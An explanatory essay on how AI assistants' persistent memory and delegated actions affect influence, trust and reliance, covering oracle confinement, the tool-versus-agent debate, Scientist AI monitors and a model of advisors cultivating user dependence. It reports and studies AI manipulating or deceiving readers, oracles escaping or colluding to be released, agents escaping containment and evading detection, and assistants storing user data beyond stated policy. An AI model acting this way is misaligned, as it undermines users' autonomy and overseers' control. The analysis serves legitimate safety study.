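# How persistent memory and delegated action change the influence of AI systems

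## How systems that answer, remember and act differ

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text in reply. Early public versions answered questions and kept nothing about the user after a conversation ended. Since 2024, their makers have added persistent memory, which is text or data about a user or past work that the software stores and gives to the model in later conversations. They have also added delegated action, which means the system carries out steps for the user, such as sending a message, buying a ticket or editing a file.

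People who study the risks of AI disagree about how much memory and the power to act matter. A system that answers one question and stores nothing can affect the world only through what the reader does with the answer. A system with months of notes on its user and a login to their bank can do more, but it is not obvious how much more, or whether the notes or the login account for the difference. Long use also changes people's habits whether or not the software stores anything, so the effects of repeated use, memory and the power to act need to be separated.

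A session is one continuous exchange, and a stateless system carries nothing about the user from one session to the next. Influence is the difference a system makes to what a person believes, decides or has done on their behalf, compared with what would have happened without it. Trust is the person's belief that the system will serve them well, and it is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is at the task. Reliance is how much the person actually follows the system or leaves matters to it. Trust and reliance can easily differ. For example, someone may doubt an assistant's tax advice but use it anyway because the form is due at midnight. Authority is the permissions and credentials that let a system act for someone. It is easier to observe than influence, trust or reliance because much of it is listed on a settings page.

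### How a fixed model comes to remember

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn input into output, and talking to the model does not change them. The context, which is the text the model receives as input, changes from one reply to the next. During a session, the software sends the exchange so far along with each new message, so the model can refer to a remark from ten minutes ago. A stateless system does not carry that text into the next session.

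Persistent memory puts some of it back. A model "remembers" that a user is vegetarian in the sense that a line to that effect arrives together with the request for a recipe. (Companies may also train later models on users' chats, but that is a slower and separate process, and it is not how an assistant recalls one person's diet.)

The simplest form of memory is a list of notes. When ChatGPT gained memory in April 2024, the model could write short statements about the user during a conversation, and the software added them to later conversations. Claude now keeps a set of short files sorted by topic. The model updates them as the user chats, and the user can open, edit or delete each one, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

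With retrieval, the software leaves old material in storage, searches it when a question arrives, and copies the relevant passages into the context. Google has little choice but to do this, because Gemini 3 can take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once and one person's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude (Venkatachary, 2026, *Building Personal Intelligence*). When a user wants restaurants near their hotel, the model first searches for the booking, the flight time and past reservations, then uses the results to answer.

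OpenAI introduced a background memory process in 2025 and rebuilt it in 2026. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes software that reads across many past chats and keeps rewriting a summary of the user, so that a planned trip to Singapore is listed as a past trip after the date passes. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about flash equipment for underwater photography. ChatGPT returned a general shopping list without memory, but with memory it named the user's camera, housing and lights and recommended a particular part. The difference is plausible, though OpenAI chose the example to showcase the feature.

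A rewritten summary is harder to inspect than a list. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the version users can read does not include everything the system may draw on, and the sources shown under a reply may leave out some of what shaped it. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT also does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* gives the same warning about Claude.

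### What ChatGPT wrote down

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a memory holds. The researchers analysed files donated by 80 regular ChatGPT users, who had requested them under the GDPR, the European Union law that entitles people to a copy of the data a company has on them. The files log each call to ChatGPT's memory tool, so the researchers could match every stored entry to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

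Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message with an explicit request to remember, store or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% on its own initiative. The researchers searched for trigger words, so they will have missed requests worded differently, but even if they missed many, ChatGPT would still have created most of the entries unprompted. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later account of the feature, which said that saved memories "relied on strong cues" such as an instruction to remember.

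The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the entries by content. It marked 28% as containing personal data under the GDPR's definition and 52% as containing psychological insights, which included desires, intentions, emotions and beliefs. Desires were by far the most common, appearing in 73% of the psychological entries. About 7% of all entries held data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, most often health, although OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive facts unless the user asked.

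The psychological figure is more reliable than the personal data figure, because the model agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on psychological labels and 74% of the time on personal data. The GDPR counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, so under a strict reading the personal share might be well above 28%.

GPT-4o, this time as judge, rated 77% of the notes as stated in or paraphrased from what the user had written, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana, which is probably true but isn't what the user said. Dash and colleagues studied the older list of saved memories, in a sample of fairly heavy users. The newer background process depends even less on user requests, so the 96% figure is unlikely to have fallen.

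### How it comes to act

A language model can act only when other software treats part of its text as a command. The developer lists the available tools in the context, each with a name and the details it needs. For example, a tool for transferring money needs an amount and two accounts. The model writes a request in that format, and a separate program checks the request, runs it and adds the result to the context. The model then continues, perhaps with another request. Where a service offers no such tool, some systems work from screenshots and issue clicks and keystrokes. This works on almost any website, but each step is harder to check.

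*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of work up to the end of August 2026, treats an agent as a combination, S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, H the "harness" of software around it, E the environment it acts on, and U the user or institution that delegates authority. The notation is only descriptive, but it shows that the same model can recommend a transfer with one harness and make one with another. Authority also varies separately from competence, so a weak model can have broad access credentials.

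Gemini Spark, Google's agent for personal tasks, shows what authority means in practice. It has access to every site the user is signed in to when it works in the user's own Chrome browser. It can also use a remote browser, which saves sign-in data for later sessions. Google designed it to ask for confirmation before some steps, including sending messages, making purchases and submitting forms. It may also hand control to the user when a site requires a password or payment details.

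Scheduled tasks let an AI system act when the user is not present. A task can run every morning or when an event occurs, such as a flight delay. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* warns that if a schedule runs while the user is offline, they may be unable to stop an unintended action. In ChatGPT, event-triggered tasks can run up to 720 times a day across an account, and a task pauses if it reaches an action that needs approval. Users do not start every task themselves. For example, linking a bank account may create a weekly report on their finances, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*.

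All three assistants named at the start now offer both memory and action. ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes ChatGPT Work, an agent that since July 2026 has been able to operate across a user's apps, files and browser. In January 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini use data from a person's other Google services, though the connections are off by default. Google's agent, Spark, is not yet available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. In August 2026 Anthropic merged the memory of Claude's chat with that of Cowork, its agent for carrying out tasks on a computer, so a remark in a chat can affect what the agent does weeks later. Memory is on by default for individual accounts, but it leaves out sensitive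 topics such as health unless the user opts in.

### One question about savings, four systems

Suppose a saver has £20,000 in a current account that pays no interest. Three months ago they told an assistant that they plan to buy a car early next year. Now, without mentioning the car, they ask whether to move the money into a one-year fixed account at 4%, which would earn £800 but charges a penalty for early withdrawal.

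| | No authority to act | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Information: the question as typed. Can change: only the saver's mind. Where the saver can stop it: at any point, by not making the transfer. | Information: the instruction and whatever the bank's pages show. Can change: the accounts it can reach, during this session. Where the saver can stop it: at the confirmation prompt or by interrupting; afterwards, only by paying the penalty. |
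| Memory | Information: the question, the car and other past remarks. Can change: only the saver's mind. Where the saver can stop it: at any point, by not making the transfer; they can also correct or delete the notes. | Information: the question, the car, other past remarks and the bank's pages. Can change: the accounts it can reach, now and in later months. Where the saver can stop it: at any confirmation prompt, by pausing the schedule or by revoking access, provided they notice in time. |

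The stateless adviser will probably recommend the fixed account and warn against locking up money the saver may need. That is sound advice if the adviser knows nothing else about the saver. An adviser with memory can take the car into account, and the better answer is then to keep the money for it easy to withdraw.

ChatGPT's finance feature comes close to this bottom-left cell. It stores "financial memories", such as a debt to one's parents, and reads balances and transactions, but it cannot change anything in the accounts, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). In OpenAI's demonstration, ChatGPT first answers a request for help with saving with general tips. Once the accounts are linked, it recommends a monthly cap of $450 on dining and an automatic transfer of $500. Access to a linked account is a permission as well as a source of information, but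 the feature belongs on the left of the table because it moves no money. Experiments would be needed to show whether such tailored advice sways people more than general advice.

Forgetting the car does the most harm when the system has authority to act but no memory. If the saver tells an agent to put the money wherever it earns most, the agent can follow the instruction exactly and still lock up the car fund. The confirmation prompt is the last chance to back out at no cost, and it helps only if the saver thinks of the car while reading it. Banks have begun to offer this kind of authority. The Next Web's *Starling launches an AI banking assistant that actually does things* (2026) reported that Starling, a British bank, launched an assistant in March 2026 that can set up savings goals and organise bill payments from a spoken or typed request.

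With both memory and delegated action, the agent keeps the car money accessible and moves the rest into savings every month. This is the best service in the table as long as the notes are right. If the saver loses their job in May and doesn't tell the agent, it will still make the June transfer.

### Influence without memory

A system in the top-left cell can still have a good deal of influence, because the saver remembers past answers and forms habits even if the system remembers nothing. A good answer in January brings them back in February with a question about pensions. By the summer they may ask the assistant before they look at the bank's own page, and they can paste in any background it lacks. Asking ChatGPT about money was already common before OpenAI offered to link users' accounts. The company reported that more than 200 million people a month were doing so.

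In one of the memory entries that Dash and colleagues reproduce, ChatGPT recorded that the user "relies heavily on advice and recommendations from ChatGPT" because doctors are hard to reach and money is short. A single entry proves little, but neither reason involves memory, and ChatGPT recorded the reliance after it had formed.

Comparing daily users of an assistant that has memory with people who never use one therefore cannot show what memory does. The comparison has to hold the amount of use fixed and switch memory on and off. Testing the effect of authority requires the same control. A system can also have authority without much influence. For example, an agent that pays a bill on the day its owner would have paid it has almost no influence on the definition above. A stateless chatbot with no authority can still influence someone, for instance by talking them out of a pension.

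### Why a lasting permission is different from a lasting memory

"Memory" is itself too coarse a word for what carries over in the bottom row of the table. Zhu and Cai distinguish six kinds of persistence, and the savings example has room for all of them:

- Interaction persistence keeps the earlier turns of a conversation available.
- Task persistence lets unfinished work resume, such as an account application that is waiting for a document.
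- Episodic memory stores observations from past encounters, the car among them.
- Skill persistence preserves a procedure that worked before, perhaps a script for comparing interest rates.
- Environmental persistence belongs to the world outside the system: the fixed account goes on existing, and its terms may change, while nobody is looking.
- Authority persistence is the bank login that still works next month.

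A system can have several of these features without having authority over anyone's affairs. Zhu and Cai cite Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and builds a library of its own working code, and a simulated town whose 25 characters, each run by a language model, keep memories and make plans. Neither system has permissions that matter to a real person.

They regard durable permissions as a qualitatively different risk from durable memory, and their reasoning is persuasive. In a system that only answers, a wrong note can have an effect only through a reply that somebody reads, whereas a system with a live permission can act without anyone reading anything first. The permission also outlasts the circumstances in which the user granted it. Rules change, assumptions stop holding, and the action may come to affect people who had no part in the original arrangement. They therefore call for renewal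 conditions, budget limits and a way to revoke permissions.

Memory and delegated action also need separate controls, because deleting an assistant's notes does not cancel its access to a bank account, and vice versa. Turning off an agent may not end its scheduled tasks permanently. Turning off Gemini Spark deletes its remote browser data and pauses its schedules, but the schedules resume automatically when it is turned on again.

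In a system that both remembers and acts, stored records can come to authorise later actions, according to *Always-On Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. A remembered preference can fill in the default settings of a tool call, and a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher. By their count, researchers have worked more on storing and retrieving such records than on governing or undoing them. A note that the saver prefers fixed accounts is harmless in a chatbot, which can only repeat it back to them, but an agent with the bank login may treat the note as an instruction about where next month's money should go.

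## The case for confining AI to answering questions

One response to the risks of memory and delegated action is to build AI systems that have neither. Researchers use the word oracle for a system that can affect the world only by answering questions. The proposal is older than today's chatbots. The people who developed it worried that a superintelligence, a system much better than humans at achieving its goals, might have the wrong goals.

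In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to control and use an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. A machine with no limbs and no network connection needs a person to carry out whatever it proposes. In a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong wrote that this alone would not make a superintelligence safe. He saw the main danger as social engineering, or gaining power by persuading or tricking people.

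Armstrong therefore proposed further restrictions. One is to let the oracle answer only yes, no or undetermined. Another is to reset it after each run, which he expected to prevent certain kinds of long-term plan. For example, a plan to win over a guard across ten conversations needs a record of what the guard fears and what the oracle has already promised. A reset deletes that record, making the oracle stateless.

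This claim is modest, because the guard still remembers every conversation and a machine that starts afresh can still be persuasive within a single one. Armstrong also thought that a superintelligence could infer a huge amount from any question, so even a reset oracle might have a good deal of information about the person asking.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Resetting an oracle does not remove its motive to manipulate a reader. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for designs in which manipulation would be impossible or would gain the oracle nothing. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will then give such an answer.

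Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose someone asks it for a company's share price in three months. Once the oracle has produced a number, a random draw decides what happens. Usually the software shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer. Occasionally the software hides the answer from everyone, waits three months, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was to the real price. They call this second case an erasure.

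The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where F is the true price, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which scores forecasts so that reporting the honest expected value earns the best expected score. One such rule is the negative of the squared error. If the price is equally likely to be 100 or 140, an answer of 120 has an expected squared error of 400, while an answer of 100 has an expected squared error of 800. Making erasures rare doesn't change which answer is best, because it shrinks both figures in the same proportion.

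Fixing the oracle's reward at zero whenever someone reads its answer removes its incentive to influence the reader. An answer designed to talk someone into releasing the oracle can work only if someone reads it, and in that case the oracle gets no reward. The argument assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic marking system or the random draw.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, so a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 when the oracle published a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero only on hidden forecasts. By their formula, a perfectly trained oracle would predict 25 for the most profitable company, which would make 32.5 if that forecast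 were published.

The design also depends on when the episode ends, an episode being the period over which reward counts. If the oracle could still receive reward after people read its answer, it would again gain from influencing them. An episode can last for months, as in the three-month share forecast, provided it never includes a reader's reaction.

### Choosing from a short list

The "low-bandwidth oracle" still has a motive to escape, but its designers limit its answers to prevent it. People read every answer, and the oracle has to choose from a list that contains nothing dangerous. In the extreme case, the list is just yes and no. For more general questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. It is hard to see how anyone would make that estimate for a machine much cleverer than they are.

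Suppose an oracle, an AI confined to answering questions, must pick which of five listed companies' shares will do best next week. One possible reward is R = (n − r) / (n − 1), where n is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's final rank. The best choice earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0. People act on the answer, so a share may rise only because the oracle picked it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

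Here too, the reward must depend only on the current answer. If it depended on many answers, the oracle could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Separate oracles could do the same. Suppose designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 possible answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for half the answer each. If they can score the halves only after receiving both, each oracle may do best by supplying half of a dangerous message that frees them both. The designers can prevent this by scoring the first answer and shutting down that oracle before starting the second.

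Erasing an AI system's memory after each session does not stop it from contributing to a long plan if its reward depends on what happens over many sessions. For example, a company would create such a reward if it trained a chatbot without persistent memory to keep customers subscribed for a year.

### The dispute over tools and agents

Both designs assume a machine that would escape if it could. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned that assumption in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critical review of a charity that worked on the dangers of superintelligence. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. It has no goal it could advance by tricking the driver.

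Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, whereas an agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate calculating from acting in most software, so he saw no reason why very intelligent software should have to act. He also distinguished tools from the oracles in the literature, which he regarded as confined agents. A tool, in his view, would have no wants of its own and so no reason to deceive anyone.

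Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute objected in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that summarising is harder than it sounds. A chess program's reason for a move is a search through billions of positions, which no user could read, so the program needs a rule for selecting what to show. If the rule favours explanations that lead to good outcomes, the program may give the user a false explanation because acting on it would turn out well. A system that only explains may therefore steer its user. Yudkowsky also disputed that software naturally makes suggestions and waits, noting that cars adjust their fuel mix without the driver's approval and trading programs place orders in microseconds.

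Other critics thought AI tools would not remain tools. In a forum discussion, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, one commenter observed that a tool would be fairly easy to turn into an agent. If only one step separates the two, someone can add it. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, argues that when someone asks a tool how best to use their resources, the tool may be the most capable resource they have, so the best plan may be to let it act.

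The fullest version of this argument is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which gives an economic reason and a technical one. The economic reason is that people slow machines down. If human approval takes up half the time in each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. People may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", humans and programs play as a team, and Gwern says that from about 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes.

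Agents have a technical advantage over tools because acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next and how long to think. It can also match any tool by declining to act, so in principle it should never do worse. However, Gwern adds that an agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

Events have supported the economic half of this argument. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all began by answering questions, and all can now act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the same explanation for the change, that agents make business sense and users want them. The technical half is less clear, because language models acquire much of their knowledge by predicting existing text, which involves no action in the world. Karnofsky considered that people might race to build agents, and replied that the right response would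 be security measures to stop them. Confinement would then be a policy that someone has to enforce.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues set out the current version of this view in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They accept that companies will want agents, but propose deliberately building AI that isn't an agent. Their "Scientist AI" would try to explain the world from observations, and would not learn to imitate or please people.

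It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could account for the data and gives each one a probability. A question-answering component then works out how likely an answer is, averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose two theories fit a patient's symptoms, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. A drug has a 90% chance of working if the first is right and a 20% chance if the second is. The system should report a 69% chance that the drug will work, since 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 90% and hide the disagreement between the two. Like Karnofsky's tool, Scientist AI calculates and reports, and its designers want it to have no preference about what the reader does next.

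Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and other software would block the action if that probability was too high. This stretches the idea of an oracle, because software acts on the answer without a person deciding to follow it. The arrangement resembles a low-bandwidth oracle with two permitted answers, allow and block. This limits the system's influence, but a mistaken approval could still let a harmful action through.

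Bengio launched LawZero, the organisation developing the system, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported that by July 2026 LawZero had a formal safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for a non-agentic AI that would monitor other models and block them when necessary. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to $300 million to speed up development, according to Fortin's *ALL IN 2026* (2026). LawZero was still building the system in November.

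In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio cites incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. These incidents make it easier to argue that an alternative to agents is needed, but they can't show whether a non-agentic system would be useful enough for people to choose it.

### Persuasion through the reader

An oracle that is persuasive enough can act through the people who read its answers. Yudkowsky tested this in informal experiments where he played a confined AI and another person played the guard, who would receive $10 for keeping him in. Armstrong's companion paper reports that Yudkowsky talked his way out in three of five attempts. Five games with such a small stake are weak evidence of how trained guards would behave, but they suggest that persuasion can work without months of acquaintance.

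The case for confinement is stronger when the concern is deliberate manipulation than when it is unintended harm. A counterfactual oracle gets no reward for persuading its reader, and a yes-or-no answer leaves little room for manipulation. But Gwern notes, citing Armstrong, that a tool's summary may omit a drawback that people would care about. He also expects users to check a tool's answers less as they use and trust it more. Resetting the tool does not undo this change, because it happens in the user.

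An accurate answer can also help someone who intends harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a user asking Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy. The model refused, but when the user claimed that they expected a coworker to treat them this way, it listed tactics to watch for, which would be just as useful to a bully.

Mattsson and colleagues modelled a defender and an attacker with exactly opposed interests, both of whom can read the AI's advice, to find out whether cleverer advice could avoid the problem. They proved that if the advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, it also always lets the attacker work out his, provided he is at least as good at computation as she is and can solve systems of linear equations. The proof works because in almost all such games, the defender's best strategy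 reduces the attacker's problem to such a system.

Mattsson and colleagues also found games in which publicly revealing part of the information helps the defender without helping the attacker. But the result shows a disadvantage of statelessness, because the theorem assumes that the AI can't tell who is asking. A system that remembered its users might have some evidence of their intentions, although a patient attacker could build up an innocent history.

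### One system with a billion readers

An oracle can have a large total effect even if its effect on each reader is limited. An answer that changes the decision of one reader in a thousand will change a million decisions if a billion people read it, whether or not the system remembers any of those readers. Gwern makes this point about Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool. So many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic, and routes chosen to suit each driver can make an area more congested.

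The best reply is that a well-designed oracle would not aim for such effects. If its reward ignores readers' reactions, it has no reason to steer a billion people towards anything in particular. That rules out a deliberate campaign, the outcome Armstrong most feared, but the side effects could still be large. A single system can give everyone the same wrong answer, whereas a billion independent advisers would make different mistakes, many of which would cancel out.

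Mass use also breaks a condition of the counterfactual design. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that nobody should put the same question to a second oracle after the first one's answer is erased, because the first could anticipate this and predict a world shaped by the second one's answer. In a popular service, thousands of people would be reading answers to a question about interest rates while the software hid one saver's answer to it. The design suits a small group asking carefully specified questions better than it suits a consumer product.

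Scale also makes a system hard to withdraw. Armstrong warned that an oracle might become so important to the economy or society that "we dare not turn it off".

### What confinement still secures

Even if both objections hold, confinement prevents harm that an AI could cause without anyone reading its answers. Armstrong considered it a definite achievement to deny a superintelligence the many ways it could physically escape if it had a manufacturing base. With an ordinary assistant, the benefit is more mundane. In the savings example, bad advice loses the saver no money until they follow it, and they may ask someone else first.

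Armstrong also argued that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe agent. People with opposed political and religious views would want very different things from a machine that acted on its own judgement, but they could agree that an oracle should stay confined and answer accurately. The argument is convincing for factual questions but less so for advice, since whether someone should lock up their savings depends partly on what they value.

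Answers are also easier to check. Armstrong suggested asking questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, then checking a random sample of perhaps a thousand answers after the oracle has replied. If all thousand are correct, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. That would reassure a laboratory with a few hundred questions, but the same rate could mean up to three million errors in a billion answers. An oracle that gave one false answer at a decisive moment would also probably pass the test. Still, people can check an important answer before using it, whereas it is much harder to arrange for someone to check an agent's overnight payments before it makes them.

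## The case that influence grows with the length of the relationship

People can ignore any single answer from an AI system, but after months of good answers, many will stop checking. The system then affects what they do, even if it can only talk. Adam Oberman, who works at McGill University and at LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, models this concern mathematically in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (August 2026). He concludes that most limits set at launch no longer protect a user once the relationship has lasted a long time.

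### An advisor and a user who comes to rely on it

In each round of the model, a person is in some situation, the advisor sends a message, and the person acts, which leads to a new situation. Oberman's example is driving directions. At first the driver checks the suggested route, but a year later they follow it turn by turn and could not find the way alone.

The influence coefficient, e, is the fraction of the person's behaviour that currently follows the advice. What happens next is a mixture:

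P(next situation) = (1 − e) × T(next situation | x) + e × D(next situation | x, m)

T gives the probabilities when the person acts on their own, and D gives them when the person follows the message. Suppose a driver would take the motorway on 80% of days, and an app recommends the back road every day. If e is 0.25, the driver takes the motorway on 60% of days, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

The coefficient itself changes from one round to the next:

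e(t+1) = (1 − d) × e(t) + h(m) × (1 − e(t))

The coefficient in round t is e(t), and d is the share of it that fades each round. The term h(m) is how strongly the message builds reliance. It is zero for a plain answer and higher for one that flatters users or makes them feel they need the advisor. The factor 1 − e(t) is the share of behaviour that does not yet follow the advice, so the same message adds less as reliance grows. With h = 0.01 and no fading, e rises from 0 to 0.01 and then to 0.0199. If the advisor keeps sending messages with the same h, e settles at h / (h + d), which is one half when h and d are equal.

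Despite its name, the coefficient measures reliance, because it can be high even if the advice changes nothing the driver does.

### Power as what a person can guarantee

Oberman defines a person's power as what they can still secure whatever the advisor says. The person picks a plan, and the definition then assumes the most damaging messages the advisor could send:

W(x, e) = max over the person's plans of (min over the advisor's messages of V)

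V is the total value of everything that follows, judged by the person's initial goals, with later rounds counting for less. When e is 0, W is what the person could achieve alone. Oberman proves that W never rises as e rises, because an advisor with more influence can always imitate one with less by using the extra influence to recommend whatever the person was about to do. The proof requires that the advisor can recommend any action open to the person, which is realistic for a system that can write any text.

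In the simplest example, the person chooses each round between a hard task they value, worth 1, and an easy task worth 0. Without an advisor, they always choose the hard task. An advisor with influence e does the most harm by recommending the easy task every time, so the person can guarantee only 1 − e per round.

Under this definition, the advisor has power over the person even if it always recommends the hard task. The person does just as well as before, but their guarantee still falls to 1 − e because they would be exposed if the advice changed. Oberman takes the idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree when they are at another's mercy, even if the other is kind. One could object that a patient with a good doctor has lost a guarantee in the same sense and is better off for it. How much the lost guarantee matters depends on how likely the advice is to turn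 bad, and the model doesn't include that probability.

### When building dependence pays

The advisor in the model maximises the approval it receives from the user over time, and nothing in the model makes it hostile. The approval in each round is q(m) + a × e. The first term, q(m), is how much the user likes the message. The second term, a × e, is extra approval from a user who already relies on the advisor, and the coefficient a sets its size. Oberman reasons that people who defer to an advisor question its answers less and so rate them higher.

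The advisor can either answer plainly or cultivate, which means giving answers that build dependence but are less useful immediately. A cultivating message therefore earns c less approval than a plain answer. A discount factor, g, between 0 and 1, represents the advisor's patience by multiplying the value of approval once for each round of delay. At g = 0.95 the advisor looks roughly 20 rounds ahead, and at g = 0.99 roughly 100.

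One cultivating message costs c now. From the next round it raises e by h × (1 − e), which raises approval by a × h × (1 − e). With each further round, this extra approval shrinks by a factor of g for the delay and 1 − d for the fading. Adding up the whole series gives the net gain:

gain = −c + g × a × h × (1 − e) / (1 − g(1 − d))

Starting from e = 0, the gain is positive only if g is above the patience threshold:

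g* = c / (a × h + c(1 − d))

An advisor at or below this threshold does best by always giving plain answers. Above it, cultivation pays at first, but each message adds less than the one before. The gain reaches zero when influence reaches

e* = 1 − c(1 − g(1 − d)) / (a × h × g)

Oberman proves that if reliance does not fade, the advisor's best strategy is to cultivate in every round until e reaches e*, then give plain answers forever. Cultivation comes first because the earlier it happens, the more rounds the advisor has to benefit from it. In his computer calculations for the case where reliance does fade, the advisor stops cultivating somewhat below e* and may have to resume now and then.

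If a were zero, reliant users would give no extra approval, and no amount of patience would make cultivation worthwhile. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle is in this position because it receives no reward for an answer that anyone reads. If c were zero, cultivation would require no sacrifice and would be worthwhile at any level of patience, so the length of the relationship would not affect the choice.

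### The worked example

Oberman's main example sets a = 1, c = 0.1 and h = 0.01, with no fading. The patience threshold is 0.1 / (0.01 + 0.1), or about 0.909, so an advisor with g = 0.95 is patient enough to cultivate. With its first cultivating message, the advisor gives up 0.1 of approval and gains 0.19 later. It stops cultivating when e reaches about 0.47, which takes 64 rounds from zero because each message removes 1% of the person's remaining independence. Someone who asks four questions a day would reach that point in 16 days, and would then follow the advice nearly half the time.

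Raising the discount factor to 0.99 changes the results considerably:

| | g = 0.95 | g = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Later approval from the first cultivating message, which costs 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Influence at which cultivation stops | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Cultivating rounds needed from zero | 64 | 229 |
| Shortest session in which cultivation pays | 16 rounds | 12 rounds |

The last row assumes that reliance returns to zero after every session, so the advisor has to recover what it gives up by sending a cultivating message before the session ends. With g = 0.95, a cultivating message at the start of a 15-round session brings in about 0.097 over the other 14 rounds, just short of the 0.1 the advisor gives up. In a 16-round session it brings in about 0.102. A more patient advisor recovers the 0.1 sooner, but always needs more than ten later rounds, because each message adds at most 0.01 per round.

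Although the incentive to send cultivating messages appears suddenly at 16 rounds, the influence they produce grows gradually with the length of the session. By the same formulas, the best strategy in a 16-round session is to send a single such message at the start, which raises influence to only 1%.

Oberman chose these numbers for illustration, and the result is sensitive to them. If reliance faded by 5% each round, the threshold would rise to about 0.952, and the advisor with g = 0.95 would never cultivate. If it faded by 10%, no advisor would. If reliance built ten times faster (h = 0.1), the threshold would fall to 0.5. The result therefore depends as much on how quickly people lose the habit of following an assistant as on how long they use it.

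### Why a check on launch day bounds nothing

Suppose a company tests its advisor before release and certifies that users do not yet follow it blindly, so e is 0. It also checks that each message cannot shift the user's behaviour by more than the current value of e. Oberman proves that this second check never blocks a message. By the mixture equation, a share 1 − e of behaviour does not depend on the message, so no message can shift behaviour by more than e.

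Meanwhile, the messages keep raising e. A cultivating message can build reliance even when it recommends exactly what the user was about to do, and so doesn't change their behaviour. An inspector who checked each message separately for its effect on behaviour would find nothing wrong.

The certificate cannot limit the eventual loss either. In the two-task example, the share of guaranteed value that the person has lost equals e. Suppose the company promises that this loss will never exceed 90%. An advisor with g = 0.991 would break the promise, because it keeps cultivating until e passes 0.9. As g approaches 1, so does the level of e at which the advisor stops, so for any limit below 100%, a patient enough advisor would exceed it. Measuring e at launch cannot rule out such an advisor, because it gives no information about g.

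The theorem concerns what a certificate can guarantee, and does not imply that most deployments end in large losses. It also applies to a rather weak check, because the shift in behaviour it permits rises with e. A company that kept measuring reliance and enforced a fixed limit would be imposing a cap, which Oberman analyses separately.

### Steering already done and guarantees lost

Oberman measures disempowerment as the gap between what the person could have achieved alone at the start and what they are now on course to achieve. He splits it into parts:

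loss = steering already done + guarantee lost − credit for helpful advice

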